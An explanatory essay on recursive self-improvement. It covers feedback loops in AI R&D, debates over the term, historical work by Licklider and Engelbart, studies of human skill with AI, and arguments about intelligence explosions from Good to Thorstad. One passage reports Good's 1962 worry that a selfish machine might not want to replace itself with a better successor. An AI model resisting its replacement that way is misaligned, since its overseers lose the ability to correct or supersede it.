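# Recursive self-improvement: feedback loops between people, computers and AI progress

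## What is recursive self-improvement, and which feedback loops are meant?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps to produce more capable AI, which then helps to produce AI that is more capable still. It is one kind of feedback loop, in which what a system produces becomes an input to what it produces next. The mathematician I. J. Good described the core idea in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, popularised the name in the 2000s. The subject was mostly speculation for decades, but part of it is now happening. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

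In one turn of the loop, a company asks its current model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. If the improvements carry over to full-sized training, the company's next model gets more training from the same chips and is more capable. The company then gives that model the training code to improve further.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests every model it releases on the code-writing half of this loop. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the test code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against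 reading them as the speed-up of a real training run. The test measures how much a model can improve code, but not how much the better code improves the next model or whether each turn of the loop brings as much as the one before.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces such models, from ideas and code to experiments and training runs. These steps overlap in practice but use different inputs.

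| Step | What happens | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Researchers decide what to try, such as a new model design or a different mix of data | Researchers' time and judgement |
| Code | Engineers and AI agents write the training software and the systems that run it | Engineers; compute to run the agents |
| Experiments | Teams try ideas out, often at small scale, and interpret the results | Researchers; a great deal of compute |
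| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from a very large body of text and other data | Compute; data |
| Post-training | The model learns from demonstrations, feedback and practice tasks to be useful at particular work | Compute; expert examples; practice tasks with checkable answers |
| Deployment | The company runs the finished model for customers and for its own staff | Compute |

Compute means computing power, and it appears nearly everywhere in the table, with different uses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them. Training compute makes the model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, including those used for research. Experiments take by far the largest share of R&D compute, at least according to the one estimate the paper cites for OpenAI. Josh You of the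 research institute Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into training that did not directly shape a public product. A company can therefore have all the code it wants and still have to wait for chips to test it on.

Researchers' salaries are also a large expense, making up around a third of the cost of training a model, according to another Epoch AI estimate cited in the same paper. Data is harder to quantify. Developers long relied on text from the internet and demonstrations by experts. More recently, in mathematics and coding, models have attempted problems and learned from whether they succeeded, as Chan and colleagues describe. Generating this data takes compute and a reliable way of checking answers, but little additional human writing.

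Researchers use all this partly to improve algorithmic efficiency, usually written *A*, which measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. *A* doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Capability can therefore rise without more chips, which makes a loop through software alone conceivable.

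### The loops and their speeds

Several loops run through this pipeline at once. They differ in generation time, the time that one full turn takes.

In the oldest feedback loop, people build better tools and use them to build even better ones. Someone has to learn each tool and change how they work before it helps, so this loop moves only as fast as people adopt the tools. Adoption can be fast. For example, Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges went from low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months.

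In the software loop, as in the example above, AI systems improve the data, algorithms, code and working methods of AI R&D, and the company uses the improved systems for the next round. Some of these gains don't require a new model. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimisations at every major layer of the company's technology, including how it runs trained models, and states that GPT-5.6 Terra matches the older GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. If the company's own cost of running a model falls by as much, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

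Gains of this sort can go back into research almost immediately. A new model takes longer because a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training. Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software loop because it is fast.

Chips create a slower feedback loop. Better chips power better chip-design tools, and did so before anyone called it RSI. AI that designs chips would strengthen this loop, but manufacturing the chips and providing buildings and electricity for them would still take years.

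Another feedback loop runs through money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute and data, which are used to make better models. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of a human knowledge worker. Such a chip might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, which would attract trillions of dollars of investment into chip production. The loop already exists on a smaller scale, since any AI company whose revenue grows can afford more chips. But AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than sales, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect. It can therefore start before the revenue arrives, and presumably it can also stop for reasons unrelated to the technology.

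Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. That is fast by industrial standards, but adding chips still takes time because it depends on factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

The algorithmic loop could turn fastest, but its strength is the least certain. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the chip-and-revenue loop stronger, because doubling computing power doubles what is available for both training and running models. Finding a better algorithm doesn't guarantee finding another.

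### The quarrel over the term

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) surged on social media after Anthropic's June 2026 report. People meant different things by it, and a July 2026 note from METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, compares their definitions. All of them involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's report, reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

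Some companies' staff may get several times more done with AI than without it, but still choose the research directions themselves. RSI is under way at such a company in Karpathy's usage of the term. In Lambert's usage, it depends on the growth curve. In Favaro and Clark's, RSI has not begun, and Anthropic accordingly writes of full RSI that "we are not there yet". These verdicts are compatible because they use the term differently. Readers who see a claim that RSI "has started", or that it is years off, need to know which usage the speaker has in mind before they can agree or disagree.

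Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions going back to 1965 and found that most of the field's terms were coined once and never reused. Even single authors use terms in more than one sense. In the month of the Anthropic report, Clark used his newsletter to distinguish a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI autonomously designs its successors, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. The acronym ASARA, for AI systems that automate AI R&D, also has more than one meaning. In one 2025 paper it means AI that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company. In another paper from that year, which shares an author with the first, it means AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

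The word "self" can also mislead, because many people picture a machine that rewrites itself. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, separates an "easy" RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" RSI, in which a system rebuilds its own design while keeping its memories and goals. The loops described above need only the easy kind.

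Technical writers use other definitions. For self-improvement, the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires a lasting change to the system, which excludes an agent that only polishes its output, because the same agent starts the next task. The essay reserves "recursive" for systems that also get better at judging, so that later rounds face a harder test. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions.

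METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gave up on RSI as a technical term and ask instead how strong the feedback is. That seems right. The broad sense excludes almost nothing by itself, because most technologies contribute something to their own improvement, but it lets us measure how strong the feedback is. The autonomous sense combines a question about growth with a question about who does the work, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the other.

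### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues replace the contested term with several narrower ones. AI R&D is *automatable* when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute. Progress that speeds up because a company hires more people does not count. In an *intelligence explosion*, as they define it, capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the same phrase for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, which is the more useful sense for most purposes.

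Automation is a matter of degree. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2026 essay that Cunningham's survey quotes, distinguishes three levels. At "adequacy", AIs can just barely keep a field going without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. A forecast of "full automation" could refer to any of the three.

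Suppose that AI does all the research at three hypothetical laboratories, each with a fixed stock of chips. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months at each laboratory. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Laboratory | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| Spurting | 12 | 10.8 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 |
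| Exploding | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Research at Fading is fully automated, but progress is slowing down. The easy ideas go first, so every doubling takes a quarter longer than the last. Automation may well have made research much faster on the day it happened, but that one-time jump did not lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but he overlooked cases like Fading.

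At Spurting, each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, so this laboratory does have self-sustaining acceleration, but it reaches a limit after the fifth doubling. Perhaps AI kept getting faster at improving one part of the training process, until that part needed so few resources that overall progress depended on the rest, which improves only at a steady pace. The doubling time settles at about eight months. Progress ends up roughly one and a half times as fast as at the start, far short of compressing years into months. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than with others.

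In Exploding, each doubling of efficiency takes half as long as the one before. By the fifth doubling, progress that once took a year takes about three weeks, which is an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. On paper, the doubling times add up to 24 months, so efficiency would become infinite in two years if the pattern held for ever. By the same arithmetic, Spurting would reach infinity in ten years if its acceleration never ran out. Any physical limit would prevent efficiency from becoming infinite in either case.

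Self-sustaining acceleration can also happen without RSI as Favaro and Clark define it. It requires the number of human researchers to stay constant, but not to be zero. A company with a fixed staff who set every research direction could therefore achieve self-sustaining acceleration, provided that each improvement in its models raised the staff's output by enough.

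## Do better tools make people better at building tools?

People were asking how much computers could raise a person's output long before any software could do research.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) describes logging his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements to a common scale. One such conversion took several hours, but once it was done he could see the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical work it involved. A machine that took over this work could change which problems people attempt, as well as how long they take.

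Licklider proposed that people set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. He called this a symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He expected the partnership to end when machines eventually outdid the human brain at most things. He guessed that it would last about 15 years, though it might be "10 or 500".

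The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, added the feedback loop. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that the thing to improve is neither the person nor the computer but a whole system, which has five parts:

- the person, with the abilities they were born with
- artefacts, meaning physical objects such as pencils and computers
- language, meaning the concepts and symbols the person thinks with
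- methods for organising the work
- training in how to use the other three

A faster computer changes only the artefacts. Someone who goes on using methods designed for paper may get little out of it.

Engelbart wanted to start with computer programmers because programs are easy to test and because his own researchers were programmers, so every aid they built would help them build the next one. He called this feedback "regenerative" and recommended assigning four to six people to get better at their own work. They would build quick, rough tools first and use those on the harder problems. He thought this research "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely", but he had no measurements to show it. He wrote that the group should adopt more scientific methods if no gains were obvious after a year or so.

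### Engelbart's three levels

Engelbart later turned the idea into a strategy for whole organisations, which he called bootstrapping. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) divides an organisation's activities into three kinds. A is its ordinary work, B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. Most organisations do hardly any C, according to *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a guide on the website devoted to his work.

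A hypothetical office designs 100 circuits a year. Designing circuits is its A activity. Its B activity is finding better design software and teaching the designers to use it, which is the job of a tools group. Its C activity is improving the tools group, which spends months on each trial and rarely asks the designers what went wrong. A manager notices both problems and fixes them. The table shows how many circuits the office might design each year, depending on where it invests.

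| Investment | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new tool for the designers (A) | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| A permanent tools group (B) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| A tools group that adds more each year (C) | 100 | 110 | 122 | 136 | 152 | 170 |
| A tools group that works with its own tools | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |

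Engelbart described the first three patterns as a one-off boost, a boost to the rate of improvement, and a boost to the rate at which that rate can increase. In the last row, the tools group also benefits from its own products, which is the feedback that gave bootstrapping its name. The group therefore improves as fast as the designers do, and output grows by 10% every year.

The C row is ahead after five years but grows more slowly in the long run. Its yearly gain increases by only two circuits each year, which is a shrinking share of the total. After year 12 the total grows by less than 10% a year, and in year 21 the last row overtakes the C row.

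The last row contains a real feedback loop, but it doesn't accelerate in the sense that matters for RSI. Output keeps doubling about every seven years. The doubling time would shorten only if a 10% improvement in the tools made the tools group more than 10% faster at finding the next improvement. If it made the group only 5% faster, the office's growth would slow, like that of the laboratory called Fading.

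### Computers that design computers

For about half a century, engineers have used computers to help design better chips. In the early 1970s, they drew the circuits of the first microprocessors largely by hand. A leading chip now has tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches it computes with, and nobody could place and check them all without software that runs on earlier chips.

The number of transistors on a chip nevertheless doubled roughly every two years for decades, rather than at shorter and shorter intervals. Maintaining this pace also required the industry to keep increasing its research effort. The most likely explanation is that the problems became harder about as fast as the tools and the growing workforce became better at solving them. Even with better design software, chips also still have to be manufactured, which is slow.

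Chip progress might have been much slower without better design tools. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagined a future in which nobody manages to automate the growing complexity of chip design, so hardware performance levels off. If he was right about the danger, feedback between chips and design tools kept growth exponential when it would otherwise have slowed. Feedback may therefore be at work even when the growth curve is steady, and its presence is poor evidence that the curve will steepen.

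Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer better known for predicting superhuman AI, thought that using computers and networks to extend human ability was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He called this "intelligence amplification". He thought it was easier because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so engineers could start from a working one. He saw the Internet as the fastest-moving project of this kind. By 1993, he claimed, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

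That score would measure the person and the workstation together, so it wouldn't show whether the person had learned anything that would remain without the workstation. This matters for people who have to choose research directions and check what AI produces, because they need to be able to tell when the AI is wrong.

### Do the people themselves improve?

The best evidence that better tools can do this comes from Go, a board game about surrounding territory with stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It used a later program, KataGo, to compare the chance of winning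 after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose substantially after 2016 and 2017.

Players might have memorised the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at cases where memory would not help. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, which are played after 99% of games have left every recorded sequence. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. Moves that broke with all earlier games improved the most, by about 1.1 points on the study's quality index, compared with 0.6 for other moves. These results suggest that the professionals learned something general about Go, though a before-and-after comparison can't fully rule out other causes.

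*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professional Go players improved little right after AlphaGo's debut. They began to play better once they had open-source programs and analysis tools that let them explore a program's reasoning, and the improvement was concentrated in the first 50 moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), DeepMind's David Silver recalls that players studied the corner sequences of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, until these became the norm in top competitions.

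Go professionals study with AI but compete without it. People who use AI at work can keep using it all day, and several studies have found that they learn less or lose skills.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

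There are also randomised experiments on programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI did work faster, spending 5.9 minutes on one task compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. But only 48% of the AI group could then accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the others.

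*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by contrast, found that AI helped students learn. Some students had access to AI while they studied, and everyone was then tested without it. One session raised the scores of students who studied without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Students with access to AI gained about a quarter more, and a smaller benefit remained a week later.

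These results are more consistent than they first appear, because people used the AI differently. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who engaged with the material kept more of what they learned than those who delegated the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help made people do worse once they had to work alone. The harm was mostly to those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

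However, the participants chose how to use the AI. Perhaps stronger or more interested learners ask for explanations, and would have learned more anyway. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold for users on the rosters of two elite programming contests. Selection is a plausible reason. Qualifying for these contests takes skill without AI, so people who let AI replace their practice don't get in. An AI company that wants its researchers to remain good judges of research may also need to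 test them without AI, since the work they produce with AI would not show whether their judgment had declined.

### Can people and tools improve together without limit?

Engelbart argued in 1962 that gains would continue because many disciplines can contribute to the system of a person and their tools, and any one improvement can set off others. He expected progress to continue until all of these disciplines had stalled. This is a reason to expect another improvement, but not to expect it to be as large or as quick as the last.

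In Go, at least one measure of human adaptation has already levelled off. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that a move in one place affects several others. In professional games this "tension" was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007 and rose from 2008, when Go programs were improving but still far from superhuman. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Tension isn't the same as skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Human error rates rise steadily through the late middle of balanced games, as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have learned to enter more complex positions, but they don't handle them as well as engines do.

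The improvement in human Go play also did not feed back into the tools. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games, so people who improved by learning from one program did not help to improve the next.

Where people still build the tools, they need time to learn each new one. Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, complained that computers were "overpowering" the human side of organisations, which bought new tools to automate methods developed around obsolete ones. They proposed developing methods and skills alongside the technology. But each new employee has to learn the methods from the start, whereas a company can copy a better program to all its machines in minutes.

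### When the human becomes the slow part

Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, tried this in a 1998 match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind, where their opponents included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were weaker players than the grandmasters, and they contributed mainly by choosing well which program to consult on each position.

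Chess engines then improved so much that a team of a person and a top engine would now be stronger without the person. Someone who overrules the engine will usually make the move worse, and someone who only approves each move slows the team down, which could lose a fast game.

People may go on contributing judgement to research for longer than they did to chess. Even so, the human share of the work soon limits how much faster it can go. In Licklider's log, preparation took 85% of his time. If a computer did that part ten times as fast and he did the rest at his usual speed, he would get through his work 4.3 times as fast. A computer ten times faster again would raise this only to 6.3, and even an infinitely fast one could not raise it above 6.7.

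Licklider wanted many users to share each computer, because computers were too fast for one person and too expensive to leave idle while that person thought. Sharing makes better use of the computer, but it doesn't help any of the users think faster. To speed up his work more than 6.7 times, Licklider would have had to hand over some of the remaining 15% as well, including choosing the questions and judging the answers. He had already seen large computer systems in which people mainly did the jobs that had turned out to be impractical to automate. He called these "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as partnerships.

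## Would a machine that can design machines set off an intelligence explosion?

A machine that did all of Licklider's work would no longer have to wait for him. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, considered what such a machine could do if it also did this work better than any person.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then takes three steps:

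1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps are hard to object to. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design something better than itself. But the third step also requires each new machine to design a better one in turn, by a large enough margin and soon enough. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies that the process repeats.

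Good's first two steps could both be true without an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, that machine designs one 5% more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Or the improvements could stay the same size but take longer and longer, as at the laboratory called Fading.

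Good had been more cautious a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he used "explosive" to mean only "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He also considered two ways the process could fail. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He suggested solving the second problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

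People still skip the step that Good skipped. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, and all but two were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it followed naturally from automating AI research. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies. But the interviewers had defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", and someone who accepts that definition may never ask why the next time should be faster.

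### A more careful version

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make every step explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for three premises, each of which assumes that nothing intervenes:

- There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
- Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

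The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Simulating a human brain neuron by neuron isn't, because a better simulation would only match the brain more closely. Today's AI comes from machine learning, which developers have extended many times, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

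The third premise is Good's argument again, and Chalmers identifies the assumption it was missing. His "proportionality thesis" says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for long enough to reach superintelligence. If that requires a hundredfold increase in some ability and each generation improves it by 10%, 49 generations are enough. At three months each, about the length of a frontier training run, they would take around 12 years. If every generation doubled the ability, seven would be enough, and they would take less than two years.

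Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean within decades, although he considers years a reasonable guess. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still doubt that AI will ever compress years of progress into months.

He also shows that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and other abilities that improve along with it. He then lists what could go wrong.

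| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | There is little room above human intelligence, people can't build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain is smaller than the last | Shrinking gains are the most serious of these |
| Correlation | AI gets better at designing AI but not at anything else that people care about | Enough abilities will probably improve together |
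| Situational | A war, a disaster or a shortage of resources stops the process | Possible |
| Motivational | People or machines choose not to build a successor, or prevent others from doing so | The most likely way for it to fail |

Chalmers answers the worry about shrinking gains by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their abilities is fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This shows that a slightly better designer can produce something far more valuable, but not that the product is itself a far better designer, which the proportionality thesis requires.

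### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment, asking how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago, but warns that minds may not behave the same way.

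The reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When *k* is below 1, every chain of neutrons dies out, but it produces more neutrons before it does. At a *k* of 0.9, each neutron leads to an average of ten in total, including itself. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, the neutron level rose and then settled after each pull. Once *k* had passed 1, the level kept climbing and doubled every two minutes.

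The final value of *k* was only 1.0006. The growth was slow enough to control because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The growth rate of AI research may likewise depend on how long each turn of the loop takes, as well as on the gain from each turn.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", *k* is well below 1. Each further gain in performance might need many times more computing power than the last, so that millions of copies of a brilliant scientist achieve little more than one. In "combustion", *k* is just above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In an "explosion", *k* is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software.

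He expects returns to be high, partly because of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve, at least for natural selection. He concedes that this is "incredibly oversimplified". He also argues that an AI could use its discoveries to do the equivalent of enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons, which people have never been able to do. How much an AI would gain that way is still unknown.

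In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two quantities that a single *k* combines. In his formula, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, defines optimisation power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter.

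The formula is easiest to follow when the system does all the research on itself. Suppose its intelligence has just doubled. To double again, it has to gain twice as much as it did the first time. The table shows how long this takes, depending on how much the first doubling increased the system's research effort and its recalcitrance.

| After a doubling of intelligence | Recalcitrance is unchanged | Recalcitrance has doubled | Recalcitrance has quadrupled |
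|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort has doubled | The same time | Twice as long | Four times as long |
| Research effort has quadrupled | Half as long | The same time | Twice as long |

Constant recalcitrance is therefore not enough for acceleration. If effort grows only in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays fixed. Rising recalcitrance doesn't always prevent acceleration either, because effort may rise faster. Effort could quadruple, for instance, if each copy of the system became twice as productive and the company could run twice as many copies.

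Bostrom thought that an explosion within months or years, or even within days, was likely. In one of his examples, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) falls as the system improves, and its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and is a thousand times higher before month 18. He expected low recalcitrance partly because an AI might find a lot of computing power and written knowledge that earlier systems had not used. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* replied that both had probably been used up already and were one-off gains anyway. This objection is stronger now that developers train their models on much of the text on the internet and use as many chips as they can get. Without those gains, the case for a fast explosion depends on research effort growing enormously.

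The table also depends on the unit used to measure intelligence. Ord notes that there is no generally agreed conception of intelligence, and Chalmers observes that an argument for an explosion can work on one scale and fail on another. If an AI's score rises from 100 to 200, its intelligence has doubled only if the scale measures intelligence meaningfully at both scores.

### Can one system pull ahead of everyone else?

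The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this at length with Yudkowsky in late 2008, doubts that any single AI could improve fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. He thinks innovation consists mostly of small improvements made by many people and firms, who then trade or copy them, so a project that is slightly ahead benefits more from everyone else's improvements than from its own.

Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson the view that the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and that it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed this summary. On this view, replacing some of those agents with machines would gradually raise the growth rate, but no one machine would matter much beside billions of people. Growth could still become very fast, and Hanson has predicted that the economy could eventually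 double every year or even every month once machines can do human work.

Yudkowsky replies that one AI could improve its own ability to make improvements, without waiting for anyone else. The structure of the AI industry partly supports both him and Hanson. A few companies train the most capable models, and they can use those models to improve their own software in private, as Yudkowsky expected. But they also depend on other firms for chips, electricity and money. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against an explosion that needs more hardware than against one that needs only better software.

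### Is intelligence in the brain or in the culture?

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a different objection in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a person's intelligence depends not only on their brain but also on their body, environment and culture, including its language, books and tools. A human brain that grew up without other people would achieve very little. Improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because the other parts would limit what it could do.

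*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's ability, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Engelbart's system of a person and their tools, language, methods and training is based on much the same idea.

However, AI systems start with human culture. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing and can use software that people have built. It can't get knowledge that nobody has yet from existing culture, and finding that knowledge may require experiments. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that an isolated machine could think its way to superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that thousands of AI researchers with a large computing cluster could make fast progress.

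Chollet also argued that we can already see from science how a self-improving system behaves, because scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and methods. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged that progress has been only roughly linear, because each discovery is harder than the last.

Even if he is right about science, that doesn't settle how AI would progress. Suppose each step forward takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. A workforce that also grows by half between steps then makes steady, linear progress. If AI does the work instead, with no new hardware, and each step doubles the amount of research it can do, each step takes only three-quarters as long as the last. If each step raises the AI's output by only 20%, each takes a quarter longer than the last. The discoveries are equally hard in all three cases, so the pace depends on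 how much each one adds to the effort available for the next.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Even exponential growth can be slow by this standard. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes 20 years with a doubling every two years.

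He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, the FDA approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive.

These figures show that recalcitrance rises, often by a lot. But they come from research by people, whose numbers don't grow when a drug or a chip improves. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. If the chips had been doing the research, and their output had grown in proportion to their transistors, research effort would have grown far more than the 18-fold that was needed. Chip progress would have accelerated sharply despite the falling productivity.

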